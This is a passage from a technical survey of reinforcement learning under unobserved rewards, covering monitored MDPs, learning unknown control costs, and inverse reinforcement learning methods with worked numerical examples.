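Parisi and colleagues solve this by separating exploration from the agent's estimates of reward. Their algorithm, later called Directed-E², counts how often the agent has tried each action in each state, including the states and actions of the monitor. If the logarithm of the time elapsed, divided by the count for the least-tried state-action pair, exceeds a threshold, the agent tries to reach that pair. Otherwise it takes the action with the highest estimated value. To learn how to reach each pair, the agent trains a separate value function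 with a reward of 1 for reaching it. The agent can always see this reward, so exploration still works when the monitor shows no reward.

The agent keeps returning to every pair, but the number of trips grows only logarithmically with time. Exploration therefore takes up a shrinking share of its steps, and its policy converges to the best one. The proof assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, that every environment reward is visible under some condition, and that the monitor never shows a false reward.

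The experiments used small grid worlds with a large coin worth 1 and small coins worth 0.1. Some had hazards such as quicksand, and in River Swim a current pushed the agent back. The monitors ranged from one that hid non-zero rewards half the time to one that required a correct sequence of penalized actions before it showed any reward. With others, the agent could ask to see the reward for a penalty of 0.2, push a button, or consult whichever of several experts was available.

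Parisi and colleagues compared their algorithm, Directed-E², with five others, including optimistic starting values, random exploration and bonuses for rarely tried actions, over 100 runs each. Only Directed-E² found the best policy in the vast majority of runs for every grid and monitor. Optimistic starting values worked perfectly when rewards were always visible and actions had predictable results, but hiding rewards at random was enough to make the method settle on worse policies.

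### Rewards that nobody ever sees

Directed-E² has no guarantee if some rewards can never be seen. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) uses a minimax goal for such cases. The agent assumes that every reward it can never see has the lowest possible value, and looks for the best policy under that assumption. In the paper's example, one door leads to a snake, another to gold bars, and a third to either a snake or a more valuable treasure chest. Since the agent can never see what is behind the third door, it should take the gold, even if the treasure is there.

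This rule is more cautious than minimising the expected cost. Suppose *w* is equally likely to be 1 or 4 and nobody ever reports the damage. The expected cost of crossing the lawn is then 4.5 minutes, so a robot that minimises expected cost crosses every time. A minimax robot plans for the worst case, *w* = 4, where the cost of crossing is 6 minutes, so it takes the path.

The agent must be pessimistic about rewards it can never see without giving up on those that are merely hard to see. To do this, the algorithm Monitored MBIE-EB alternates between two kinds of episode. In "observe" episodes, the agent receives an artificial bonus for trying to see rewards it has not yet seen, and the bonus shrinks after each failed attempt. In "optimize" episodes, it assumes the worst about any reward it has never seen but remains optimistic about its other estimates. In the experiments, the number of observe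 episodes grew logarithmically with the total number of episodes.

Kazemipour and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the agent is close to the minimax policy on all but a limited number of steps. The bound on that number, the first of its kind for monitored MDPs, is proportional to 1/ρ, where ρ is the smallest non-zero chance of seeing a reward. If a monitor shows a reward only one time in twenty, the bound is twenty times as large as if it always showed it. They also show that no algorithm can avoid this dependence in a simpler bandit problem.

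Their main test was a grid with a treasure chest worth 1, gold bars worth 0.1 and a snake with a penalty of 10. Some other squares also had a penalty of 10, but the agent could never see it. A button switched the monitor on, at a penalty of 0.2 per step. The new algorithm learned to avoid the squares with hidden penalties and reach the treasure, even when the monitor worked only 5 percent of the time. It needed 30 percent fewer steps if it was given a model of the monitor's behavior in advance. Directed-E² kept visiting the squares with hidden penalties because its initial estimates for them were random and were never corrected. Starting with pessimistic estimates would have fixed this, as Kazemipour and colleagues acknowledge. Across 48 other benchmarks, the new algorithm did better than Directed-E² on 43 and about the same on five.

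Both algorithms keep counts for every state, which is impossible in large problems. Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2025), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, used neural networks for a simulated plant-watering robot with more than 10¹⁸ possible states. The robot received a reward of 1 for watering a dry plant and −1 for watering a wet one, and it could ask to see its reward for a penalty of 0.2. One network learned to predict rewards from the steps where the robot saw them, and a second used the predictions to learn action values. The robot soon watered well without asking to see its reward. A version that counted every unseen reward as 0 kept asking all the time, and one that ignored steps with unseen rewards asked whenever it watered a plant.

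When the monitor covered only half the room, the robot also learned to water plants properly in the other half, where it never saw a reward. Nothing it had seen ruled out the possibility that watering was harmful there. It succeeded because the network predicted similar rewards for similar plants, and in this case the rewards were similar.

The same assumption failed when Mohammedalamen and Bowling put cacti in the unmonitored half. Watering a cactus carried a penalty of 1, but the robot never saw it and watered cacti about as often as other plants. In a further test, they trained 500 reward networks and chose policies that did well under the most pessimistic predictions from random samples of ten. These policies watered one unfamiliar kind of plant only a fifth as often as the original robot, while watering familiar plants at least as often. Such caution would lose reward if the unfamiliar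 plants did need water.

### Learning a cost while controlling a machine

Control engineers usually know the cost and have to learn the dynamics. Bhuyan, Mukherjee and Wierman (2026), in *SCaLE*, consider the reverse, in which the controller can choose its settings exactly but does not know what they cost. One of their examples is a data centre that adjusts its cooling fans as the computing load changes. In each round, the controller learns the ideal settings *v*, chooses its actual settings *x*, and pays

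½ (x − v)ᵀ A (x − v) + ½ ‖x − x_previous‖²

The first term is the penalty for missing the target, and the second is the wear caused by changing the settings. The matrix A, which describes how the fans affect the servers, is unknown. After each round, the controller gets one noisy reading of the first term.

With a single fan, A is a number. If A is 1, the best long-run rule closes 62 percent of the gap to the target in each round, as the regulator did for the cart. If A is 4, missing the target carries a larger penalty, and the rule closes 83 percent. A controller that always jumps straight to the target never learns which rule to use, because the first term is then 0 whatever A is, and the reading contains only noise.

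SCaLE therefore begins by deliberately missing the target by random amounts. It then finds the matrix with the smallest trace (the sum of its diagonal entries) that fits the readings to within the noise. After that, it stops learning and uses this estimate to compute how far to move in each later round, with a recursion similar to the Riccati equation.

Larger deliberate misses add more regret but stand out better from the noise. Estimating A to within ε adds about 1/ε to the regret, and the remaining error then adds about ε per round. Over T rounds, total regret is lowest, at about T^(1/2), when ε is about T^(−1/2). Bhuyan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on this rate if it learns from the same readings and always moves part of the way from its previous settings to the target. The rate rises to T^(2/3) if some combinations of settings have no effect on the first term, because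 small errors about those combinations can build up from round to round.

In simulations with four settings and up to 2,000 rounds, SCaLE had much lower regret than a controller that always jumped to the target. It also beat two controllers that learned from their readings without exploring deliberately, even though one of them received noiseless readings. SCaLE still did better than the others when the target occasionally made enormous jumps, a case the regret proof does not cover because the jumps had infinite variance.

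SCaLE requires advance knowledge of the number of rounds, the number of independent directions in which a miss is penalised, and a limit on the noise. Bhuyan and colleagues also chose the length of the exploration phase by minimising the regret, which an engineer could not calculate without knowing A. However, the best setting barely changed as they raised the noise limit from 1 to 10,000, so a fixed value may work in practice.

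The SCaLE paper contrasts its method with inverse optimal control, which infers a cost from recordings of an expert. SCaLE needs no expert, but it does need a measurement of the cost after each action.

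## What observed behaviour reveals about a reward

An observer who cannot measure the reward must infer it from behaviour. Many rewards remain possible even in the most favourable case, where the observer knows the dynamics and the demonstrator's action in every state, and knows that this policy is optimal.

Suppose a human courier always takes the 5-minute path instead of the 2-minute route across the lawn. This shows that *w* is at least 3, but it could be as high as 3,000. Even this bound assumes that the observer knows how much the courier minds losing a minute. If the penalty is *m* for each minute and *d* for damaging the grass, the behaviour shows only that *d* is at least 3*m*. That condition holds for a courier who minds neither delay nor damage (*m* = *d* = 0), and for one who enjoys long walks and doesn't care about the grass (*m* < 0, *d* = 0).

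### The feasible reward set

The feasible reward set contains every reward under which the observed policy would be optimal. In 2000 Ng and Russell gave an exact test for membership, for an MDP with finitely many states in which the reward depends only on the state:

(P_π − Pₐ) (I − γP_π)⁻¹ R ≥ 0, for every action *a*

R lists the reward for each state. P_π is a table whose row for state *s* gives the probability of each next state when the demonstrator follows the policy π, and Pₐ is the same table for an agent that takes action *a* everywhere. I is the identity matrix. The product (I − γP_π)⁻¹R equals R + γP_πR + γ²P_π²R + …, which is the value of each state under π. So from every state, the average value of the next state must be at least as high under the demonstrator's action as under any other action. The immediate reward doesn't affect this comparison because it is the same for every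 action.

If R is zero everywhere, the left side is zero, so R passes the test for any policy. A constant reward passes for the same reason. The sum of two rewards that pass also passes, as does any positive multiple of one. The zero reward passes because the test requires the policy to be optimal but allows other policies to be equally good, and under the zero reward all policies are equally good.

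Zhao, Wang and Bai (2024), in *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?*, turn the test into a recipe for building feasible rewards, including ones that depend on the action. They use episodes of fixed length, but with discounting the recipe is

r(s, a) = V(s) − γ Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′) − G(s, a)

V can be any function of the state, and it becomes the value function of the resulting reward. G is the gap between the best action and action *a*, which is zero for the actions the demonstrator takes and can be any non-negative number for the others. Zhao and colleagues call this formula the reward mapping, because it turns each choice of V and G into a feasible reward, and every feasible reward comes from some choice.

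The recipe also shows that an optimal policy reveals little about the reward. With 10 states and 5 actions, a reward consists of 50 numbers. If the demonstrator takes one action in each state, V has 10 free numbers and G has 40, and the observer learns from the policy only that the 40 in G are not negative.

### Kalman's question

For the cart on a rail, the forward calculation went from the weights *q* on position and *r* on pushing to the rule u = −Kx, with K = P / (r + P). An observer who has measured K can run it in reverse. Rearranging gives P = rK / (1 − K). The Riccati equation can be written as P = q + rK, so

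q / r = K² / (1 − K)

If a cart follows u = −0.618x, the ratio of its position weight to its pushing weight is 1. A gain of 0.5 implies a ratio of 0.5, and a gain of 0.9 implies a ratio of 8.1.

A gain of 1.5 gives a ratio of −4.5, which would mean rewarding the cart for being away from the mark or for pushing hard. The rule is still stable, since the cart moves from 10 to −5, then to 2.5, and so on towards the mark. But no ordinary quadratic cost can explain it, because the rule uses a push of 15 units to move the cart from 10 to −5, when a push of 5 units would have left it just as close to the mark, at +5.

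Kalman's question is therefore whether any cost makes a given rule optimal and, if so, how many do. For this cart, such a cost exists if K lies between 0 and 1, and it is unique apart from its scale.

Both answers are more complicated for machines with several state variables. If there are fewer motors than state variables, infinitely many weights on the state can produce the same rule, even after the engineer has fixed the weights on the motors. Nguyen and Dao (2026), in *Data-Driven Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Linear Systems with Model Uncertainty*, also give a stable rule that no ordinary cost explains. Two quantities each halve at every step on their own, and the motor can push only the first. The rule pushes the first quantity in proportion to the second, regardless of the first quantity's own value. Ignoring that value makes sense only if the first quantity has no cost, and then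 pushing it wastes effort.

When a machine copies an expert who used a slightly different machine, the rule that reproduces the expert's motion may not be optimal for any ordinary cost. Nguyen and Dao add a term to the cost that multiplies the state x by the push u, and they prove that every stable rule is then optimal for some cost. For the cart with a gain of 1.5, one such cost is (u + 1.5x)², or 2.25x² + 3xu + u², which is zero when the cart follows the rule and positive otherwise. A wide enough class of costs can therefore explain any behaviour, but some of those costs, like this one, only restate the behaviour.

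Recent work recovers costs from recordings when the dynamics are also unknown. Yu and colleagues estimate the gain from a single recording of an expert by fitting a linear relation between states and controls, then search for dynamics and weights that together would make that gain optimal. They recast the search as a convex problem, in which every local minimum is global, and prove that the error shrinks at least as fast as 1/*k* after *k* iterations. In their simulations, the method converged about ten times as fast as an established gradient-based method. It needs a recording in which the state varies enough to determine the gain.

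Nguyen and Dao's method allows the learner's machine to differ from the expert's. The learner tries varied inputs on its own machine to estimate the dynamics, works out which gain would reproduce the expert's motion, and solves one convex problem to find a cost and a stable rule close to that gain. It doesn't need a stable controller to begin with, as earlier methods often did. Du, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Optimal Control for Linear Quadratic Problem with Poisson Jumps*, handle systems subject to sudden random shocks, such as cyberattacks or credit defaults. Their learner chooses the weight on control freely and starts with a low weight on the state. It then repeatedly raises the state weight by an amount that depends on the squared gap between the expert's gain and the best gain under the current weights, stopping when the two gains match.

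All three methods look for a cost that reproduces the expert's rule, and any such cost counts as a solution. Du and colleagues show that the expert's cost can be the sum of two others, each of which would produce the same rule alone.

### Potential shaping

One source of ambiguity is present in every MDP. Take any bounded function Φ of the state, called a potential, and change the reward to

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) + Φ(s) − γ Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) Φ(s′)

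At step *t* of a run, the change adds γᵗΦ(sₜ) to the return and subtracts, on average, γᵗ⁺¹Φ(sₜ₊₁). The next step adds that second amount back, so everything cancels except Φ(s₀), the potential of the starting state. The value of every policy from a given state therefore changes by the same amount, and the best policy stays the same. Ng, Harada and Russell published this result in 1999 for engineers who wanted to give a learning agent extra rewards for making progress without changing which behaviour was optimal. For an observer, the result means that the original reward and all its shaped versions explain the agent's behaviour equally well.

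A noisily rational demonstrator reveals more than a perfect one, because the frequency of each choice shows how strongly the demonstrator prefers it. If a courier takes the path 95 percent of the time, the log odds are 2.94, which equals β(*w* − 3). If β is 1 per minute, *w* is 5.94. A perfect courier would have revealed only that *w* is at least 3.

Noisily rational choices still don't reveal whether a reward has been shaped, because shaping raises the values of all the actions in a state by the same Φ(s), which leaves those choices unchanged. Kang also gives the converse, crediting the econometricians Magnac and Thesmar (2002) and Cao and colleagues. If two rewards lead to the same noisily rational policy under the same dynamics and discount factor, they differ only by shaping.

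Cao and colleagues put the result in terms of the value function. Choose any function *v* of the state. For an observed policy π that gives every action some probability, the reward

r(s, a) = (1/β) log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

makes π the noisily rational policy and *v* its value function. To check this, add the discounted average of *v* over the next states, which turns the reward into the action value Q(s, a) = (1/β) log π(a | s) + v(s). Putting that into the noisily rational formula gives back π, and the smoothed maximum of Q gives back *v*. So the policy carries no information about the value function. With 10 states and 5 actions, the choice probabilities determine 40 of the reward's 50 numbers, and the other 10 are the values of *v*, one for each state.

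If *v* is zero everywhere, the reward for an action is 1/β times the logarithm of how often the demonstrator takes it. Like the cost (u + 1.5x)², this reward restates the behaviour. The demonstrator also has no reason to look ahead, since every future is worth the same. Cao and colleagues point out that many inverse reinforcement learning methods tacitly assume such a demonstrator.

They tested the theorem on a random problem of this size with a discount factor of 0.95. From six random starting points, the learner found rewards whose policies matched the demonstrator's almost perfectly, but none was the true reward. More data could not have helped, since the learner already had the exact policy and dynamics.

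### When the ambiguity matters

How much of this matters depends on what the reward is for. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish imitating a demonstrator from learning the demonstrator's preferences. A wrong reward is good enough for imitation if it leads to the right behaviour, but learning preferences requires the reward itself to be right.

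Some ambiguity is harmless for either purpose. Multiplying a reward by a positive number never changes which policy is best, and neither does adding a constant to every reward, provided the agent cannot affect the number of steps. Shaping is more troublesome because an agent may use the reward in an environment with different dynamics.

Suppose *w* is 6, so crossing the lawn is equivalent to 8 minutes. The path leads to the front door of the second building and the lawn to the back door. Discounting is negligible over such a short trip. The rival reward in this table is a shaped version of the true one, with a potential of −10 at the back door and zero elsewhere.

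| Step | True reward | Rival reward |
|---|---|---|
| Take the path | −5 | −5 |
| Cross the lawn | −8 | +2 |
| Go in by the front door | 0 | 0 |
| Go in by the back door | 0 | −10 |

Under both rewards, a trip by the path totals −5 and a trip across the lawn totals −8, so an observer cannot tell the rewards apart from any record of a courier's choices, whether perfect or noisy.

Then builders close the front door, and the path now leads round to the back. The path is still better under the true reward, at −5 against −8 for the lawn, but under the rival reward it now totals −15, while the lawn still totals −8. A robot that has learned the rival reward starts crossing the lawn and loses the equivalent of 3 minutes on every trip.

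This is consistent with the 1999 result, which holds for every set of dynamics, because Ng, Harada and Russell attached the change in reward to the state in which the agent actually arrives. If the robot had stored "+10 for arriving at the back door", it would have collected that bonus on the new route too, and the −10 for going in would have cancelled it. The rival reward instead attaches the bonus to crossing the lawn. The two bonuses were equivalent in the original building because crossing the lawn always led to the back door and was the only way to reach it.

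The same problem arises with the cart, where the costs x² + u² and (u + 0.618x)² both lead to the rule u = −0.618x. With a motor three times as strong, the cart's next position is x + 3u. The best rule under the first cost is then u = −0.303x, which gives a total cost of 110 from x = 10. The best rule under the second cost is still u = −0.618x, which now makes the cart swing from one side of the mark to the other and raises the total to 511, measured by the first cost.

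### Removing the ambiguity

If a change in the dynamics can expose a wrong reward, watching a demonstrator before and after such a change can help to find the right one. Let the potential at the back door be φ instead of −10. In the original building, every shaped reward makes the path better than the lawn by 3 minutes. After the front door closes, the path is better by 3 + φ minutes. If a noisily rational courier still chooses the path exactly as often as before, φ must be zero. A perfectly rational courier who keeps choosing the path shows only that φ is at least −3.

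Cao and colleagues prove a general version for two noisily rational demonstrators who share a reward but face different dynamics or have different discount factors. Each demonstrator's behaviour determines the reward except for an unknown value function. Since the reward is the same for both, each state-action pair gives one linear equation, so there are SA equations for 2S unknown values, where S and A are the numbers of states and actions. If the two situations differ in enough ways, the equations either fix the reward up to a constant or have no solution, in which case no single reward fits both demonstrators.

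Different discount factors help because a policy depends on both the immediate reward and the value of what follows, and the two demonstrators weight them differently. In linear-quadratic problems with quadratic rewards, a different discount factor is always enough. When Cao and colleagues gave their learner a second policy, with a discount factor of 0.25, it recovered the true reward up to a constant from all six starting points, with errors about a tenth as large as before.

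The extra observation does not always help. If actions have no effect on the next state, changing the discount factor does not reveal how good one state is compared with another. If the two situations are nearly the same, the equations are nearly redundant, and small errors in the estimated policies become large errors in the reward. The observer also has to know both discount factors and be sure that the two demonstrators have the same reward, which is easier to arrange in simulation than with people.

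A deadline can replace a second demonstrator. On the last step, the only future value is a final reward, which Cao and colleagues assume the observer knows, so choices on that step reveal differences in immediate reward. Earlier choices reveal those differences combined with the value of the future. If the reward does not change over time, comparing earlier choices with the last one can separate immediate reward from future value. This works only if the demonstrator can reach every state in the same number of steps and the available actions lead to enough different mixtures of states. If the states fall into two groups that the demonstrator visits alternately, adding *c* to the rewards in one group and subtracting *c*/γ from those in the other never changes a decision.

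Observers can also remove the ambiguity by assuming they know the reward for one action in each state, as economists often do. Kang explains that in a well-known study of bus maintenance, this action was replacing the engine, and its cost was part of the model. The log-odds of the other actions against the known one first give the differences in action value. Because the reward for the known action is given, Bellman's equation for that action then has a single solution for the value of every state. Finally, subtracting the discounted value of the next state from each action value leaves the reward.

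Kang calls this assumption a normalisation because it does not limit which behaviour the model can represent. That is true under the original dynamics, but a wrong value can still make predictions under new dynamics wrong. An economist who sets the reward for going in by either door to zero gets the courier's true reward. But if going in by the back door were as bad as losing 10 minutes, perhaps because of a steep staircase, the same assumption would give the wrong forecast for the day the front door closes.

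Another common assumption is that the reward depends only on the state. Cao and colleagues show that this fixes the reward up to a constant in many MDPs, including those with predictable dynamics, if a chain of choices connects all the states. Two states are directly connected if a demonstrator in some third state could have gone to either. The assumption can be false, since many policies have no state-only reward that explains them, but the observer can check whether one exists.

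### How much data it takes

Real observers have limited records, so they must also estimate the dynamics and the policy. Zhao and colleagues ask whether this makes inverse reinforcement learning harder than ordinary reinforcement learning. Finding one feasible reward takes no data, because the zero reward is always feasible. They therefore require the learner to estimate the whole reward mapping closely enough that, for every choice of V and G, it produces nearly the same reward as the true mapping.

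Earlier definitions of "nearly the same" had drawbacks. Some required accuracy even in states that no policy could reach, which is practical only with a simulator that can start in any state. Another took too little account of errors in the estimated dynamics, and Zhao and colleagues construct pairs of problems that are identical under that definition but generate very different rewards. They instead measure the difference between a policy's values under the two rewards, averaged over the states the policy visits.

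The offline algorithm Reward Learning with Pessimism works from a fixed set of recorded episodes. In each state, the record includes either an action the expert chose or a yes-or-no label for whether the expert might have taken the recorded action. The algorithm counts transitions to estimate the dynamics and counts labels to find which actions the expert uses. It puts both estimates into the reward mapping, then subtracts a penalty that is larger for states and actions with few records. With high probability, the resulting reward is no higher than the true mapping's reward for any state and action.

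For episodes of H steps, the algorithm needs about H⁴S²C/ε² episodes in the worst case to get within ε, ignoring logarithms and smaller terms. C measures how well the records cover the states and actions that the policy of interest visits. If that policy is the expert's and the records also come from the expert, C is 1, and H³ can replace H⁴ if the rewards are bounded by 1. When the records show chosen actions, the general bound also has a smaller term that grows as the expert's rarest action becomes rarer, because rare actions are easy to miss.

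The online algorithm, Reward Learning with Exploration, collects its own data. It first explores without a reward, much as the methods of Jin and colleagues do, until it can reach every part of the environment that matters. It then gathers labelled episodes and runs the offline algorithm on them. This takes about H⁴S²A/ε² episodes and gives an estimate that is accurate for every policy at once.

| Setting | Episodes that are enough | Episodes that any method needs |
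|---|---|---|
| Offline | H⁴S²C/ε² | H²SC · min(S, A)/ε² |
| Online | H⁴S²A/ε² | H³SA · min(S, A)/ε² |

Apart from the powers of H, the two columns match when there are at least as many actions as states, but most problems have far more states than actions. With 1,000 states and 10 actions, the columns differ by a further factor of 100, and Zhao and colleagues leave open whether better lower bounds could close the gap. The online result also applies only when ε is at most H⁻⁹(SA)⁻⁶. For 10 steps, 10 states and 2 actions, that is about 10⁻¹⁷, so the formula describes how the requirement grows but can't be used to estimate how many episodes to collect.

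Zhao and colleagues conclude that inverse reinforcement learning is, in a certain sense, "not much harder than standard RL". Offline, it needs a similar amount of data to ordinary reinforcement learning, except for an extra factor that can be as large as S. This factor arises because the estimate has to be right for every V at once, and it shrinks if the learner considers only a limited family of value functions. A learner that explores before anyone has specified a reward needs the same extra factor of S. Most of the data goes into learning the dynamics, and identifying the expert's actions adds little.

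The comparison concerns how much data is needed to estimate the mapping, which produces a reward only once V and G are chosen. Zhao and colleagues also prove that an estimated mapping can carry over to a new environment that is similar enough to the old one, but this guarantee also applies to each choice of V and G separately. Even with unlimited records of the courier in the original building, the algorithm would produce both rewards in the table above, the true one when the back door is given a value of 0 and the rival when it is given a value of −10.

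## How inverse reinforcement learning picks one reward

Many rewards fit the same behaviour, so every method of inverse reinforcement learning needs a rule for choosing among them. Most methods describe a situation by its features, which are numbers that might matter to the demonstrator, such as minutes travelled and lawns crossed. They assume the reward is a weighted sum of the features, so only the weights are unknown. The table lists the four best-known rules.

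| Rule | Input | Computation | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest margin | The demonstrator's whole policy and the dynamics | One linear programme | One reward |
| Feature matching | Recorded runs, features and the dynamics | A series of trial rewards, with the best policy for each | A set of policies that together match the demonstrator's average features |
| Maximum entropy | Recorded runs, features and the dynamics | The weights that make the recorded runs most probable | One list of weights and a noisily rational policy |
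| Bayesian inference | Recorded actions, the dynamics, β and a prior | The probability of each reward, given the actions | A probability distribution over rewards |

### The largest margin

The rule in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* is to pick the feasible reward under which the demonstrator's policy beats the alternatives most clearly. In the notation of Ng and Russell's test for feasible rewards, the observer maximises

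Σₛ minₐ [ (P_π − Pₐ) (I − γP_π)⁻¹ R ]ₛ − λ Σₛ |R(s)|

The minimum runs over the actions the demonstrator does not take, so the first term adds up the gaps in future value between the demonstrator's action and the next-best one. The second term penalises large rewards, and a high λ sets most of them to zero. The feasibility test remains as a constraint, and no reward may exceed a chosen limit in size. The resulting problem is a linear programme, which standard software solves quickly. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) give a variant that adds up the gaps between the demonstrator's action and every other action.

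Suppose a courier always takes the path, and the observer allows *w* to be anything from 0 to 20. The gap between the two routes is *w* − 3, and the rule maximizes this gap, so it selects *w* = 20. With a limit of 3,000, it would select 3,000. Subtracting a penalty of λ*w* doesn't change the answer until λ exceeds 1, when it drops to 3, the smallest feasible value. The observer's choice of limit and penalty therefore determines which feasible value the rule selects.

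An observer also rarely knows the demonstrator's whole policy. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* describes Ng and Russell's version that works from recorded runs, which replaces the table of rewards with a weighted sum of features.

### Matching features

In 2004 Abbeel and Ng aimed only to perform as well as the demonstrator, not to find the right reward. If the reward is θ · φ(s), where φ(s) lists the features of a state and θ their weights, then the value of a policy is θ · μ. Here μ is the expected discounted sum of the features that the policy collects. A learner whose μ is within a distance ε of the demonstrator's does nearly as well without knowing θ, because their values differ by at most ε for every θ of length 1 or less.

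The algorithm starts with an arbitrary policy. It finds the weights under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the largest margin, computes the best policy for those weights, and adds that policy to the list. It repeats these steps until the margin is below ε. An engineer can then choose a policy from the list, or the machine can pick one at random before each run, with probabilities that make its average features match the demonstrator's. For a courier who takes the path on 80 percent of trips, the machine would pick "always take the path" 80 percent of the time and "always cross the lawn" 20 percent of the time.

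Abbeel and Ng prove that the number of recorded runs needed is at most (2k / (ε(1 − γ))²) log(2k/δ), where *k* is the number of features and δ is the permitted chance of failure. With 64 features, 95 percent confidence and an error of a tenth of the largest possible return, that is about 100,000 runs. Their experiments needed far fewer. On a grid of 128 by 128 squares, with one feature for each of 64 blocks, the algorithm came close to the demonstrator's performance after a few runs. A learner that copied the demonstrator's action in every state it had seen, and acted at random elsewhere, needed many more runs.

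They also drove a simulated car for two minutes in each of five styles, including one that hit as many cars as possible. The algorithm reproduced all five, although a person chose the final policy from its list each time. In one style, the driver stayed in the middle lane and ignored the other cars. The learned policy collided about as often as the driver had, but its reward gave collisions a small positive weight, which would mean the driver wanted them.

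### Maximum entropy

Many distributions over runs can have the same average features. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) choose the one with the highest entropy, which is the most evenly spread distribution that still matches those averages. Any other choice would favour some runs over others with no basis in the features.

Let P(ζ) be the probability of a run ζ, f(ζ) the total features along it, and f̃ the demonstrator's average features. The task is to maximise −Σ P(ζ) log P(ζ), subject to Σ P(ζ) f(ζ) = f̃ and Σ P(ζ) = 1. With multipliers θ and λ for the two constraints, setting the derivative for each P(ζ) to zero gives

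−log P(ζ) − 1 + θ · f(ζ) + λ = 0

so that

P(ζ) = exp(θ · f(ζ)) / Z(θ), where Z(θ) = Σ exp(θ · f(ζ))

The multipliers θ are reward weights. This is the noisily rational formula applied to whole runs, with β absorbed into the weights.

To find θ, the learner maximises the average log-probability of the recorded runs, L(θ) = θ · f̃ − log Z(θ). The derivative of the first term is f̃. The derivative of log Z(θ) is Σ f(ζ) exp(θ · f(ζ)) / Z(θ), which is the average of f(ζ) under P. Therefore

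∇L(θ) = f̃ − Σ P(ζ) f(ζ)

The gradient of L is the demonstrator's average features minus those of the policy that the current reward produces. When the dynamics are deterministic, L has no local maxima lower than its global maximum, so following the gradient leads to the best fit.

The courier crosses the lawn on 20 percent of trips, and the penalty for a minute is fixed at 1. If the learner starts with a crossing penalty of *w* = 0, its policy crosses on 95 percent of trips. The gradient for the crossing weight is 0.20 − 0.95 = −0.75, so the learner raises the penalty. With a step size of 4, *w* goes from 0 to 3.01, then 4.20, then 4.33, and settles at 4.39, where the learner's policy also crosses on 20 percent of trips.

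If the learner also has to find the weight on minutes, the same procedure, starting from zero, ends with a reward of +0.42 per minute and −0.14 per crossing, which implies that the courier likes long walks. This reward also predicts crossings on exactly 20 percent of trips. The courier always chose between the same two routes, so the record determines only the difference in reward between them, which isn't enough to determine two weights. Trips between other buildings, with paths of other lengths, would let the learner determine both.

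The derivation assumes predictable dynamics. For random dynamics, Ziebart and colleagues used an approximation that works if chance has little effect on the demonstrator's choices. A later version, maximum causal entropy (2010), accounts for the demonstrator's inability to foresee chance events. It leads to the noisily rational policy with the smoothed maximum, and its gradient has the same form as the original method's.

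### Bayesian inference

A Bayesian observer keeps every candidate reward and assigns each a probability. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) starts from a prior distribution over rewards. It then multiplies each reward's prior probability by the probability that a noisily rational demonstrator with that reward would have taken the recorded actions.

Suppose *w* is equally likely to be 1 or 9, β is 1 per minute, and the robot sees one walker take the path. If *w* is 1, the lawn is equivalent to 3 minutes and the path to 5, so a walker takes the path with probability 1/(1 + e²) = 0.12. If *w* is 9, the lawn is equivalent to 11 minutes, and the probability is 1/(1 + e⁻⁶) = 0.998. By Bayes' rule, the probability that *w* is 9 rises from 0.5 to

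0.998 / (0.998 + 0.119) = 0.89

A second walker on the path would raise the probability that *w* is 9 to 0.99. If the second walker crossed the lawn instead, it would fall to 0.02. Crossing is much stronger evidence because it would be a 6-minute mistake if *w* were 9, while taking the path would be only a 2-minute mistake if *w* were 1. The update also depends on β. If β were 0.1, the first walker would raise the probability only to 0.59.

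The prior can include what the observer already knows. Ramachandran and Amir suggest one that favours rewards near zero when few states matter, and one that favours extreme values when a task has a few goals. For adventure games, they used a prior that links the rewards of neighbouring states, and it gave more accurate rewards than priors that treated each state separately. They also prove that Ng and Russell's linear programme finds the most probable reward under a Laplacian prior if the demonstrator's policy is optimal and fully known. So the margin rule amounts to a Bayesian calculation that has an unstated prior and returns only the most probable reward. That reward can be unrepresentative when several quite different rewards are plausible.

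When there are many states, the observer cannot list every possible reward, so it samples them. The algorithm PolicyWalk moves from one reward to a randomly chosen neighbour, and accepts or rejects each move according to the ratio of the two rewards' probabilities. The average of the samples estimates the mean reward, which is often enough for planning. In tests on random problems with 10 to 1,000 states, these estimates were closer to the true rewards than those from Ng and Russell's method, and the resulting policies lost less value. The demonstrators were imperfect learners and short-sighted planners, so the tests suited a method that allows for mistakes.

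Ramachandran and Amir score each action by its value if the demonstrator acts optimally afterwards, whereas the maximum-entropy rule scores whole runs. Ziebart and colleagues illustrate the difference with three equally good routes, two of which share their first road. Scoring actions gives the two first roads equal probability, so the separate route gets 50 percent and the other two get 25 percent each. Scoring whole runs gives each route a third. Neither method is always more realistic. If the two routes that share a road differ only by a trivial detour, most people would count them as one, and the 50–50 split at the first junction would be the better prediction.

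### A control problem inside every learning step

The second term of the maximum-entropy gradient is the average features of the current policy, and computing it means finding that policy. Listing all the runs is hopeless, because three choices at each of 20 junctions already make about 3.5 billion routes. Ziebart and colleagues instead work backwards from the destination. For predictable dynamics, the recursion is

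Z(s) = Σₐ exp(r(s, a)) Z(s′)

Taking logarithms of the recursion for Z(s) gives Bellman's equation with a smoothed maximum, where log Z(s) is the value of the state. This backward pass gives the probability of each action. A forward pass then uses those probabilities, beginning at the starting point, to compute how often the policy visits each state and therefore which features it collects.

Every change in the weights changes the policy, so the learner has to repeat both passes. The road map in Ziebart's study had 900,000 possible moves between road segments. For trips of up to 200 segments, one backward pass takes 180 million small calculations, and each destination needs its own pass. Feature matching also solves a control problem in every round, and Bayesian sampling needs the action values for every reward it considers. PolicyWalk saves some work by checking whether the old policy is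 still optimal for the new reward and, if not, updating it instead of starting again. The linear programme avoids this repeated computation only because it is given the demonstrator's complete policy.

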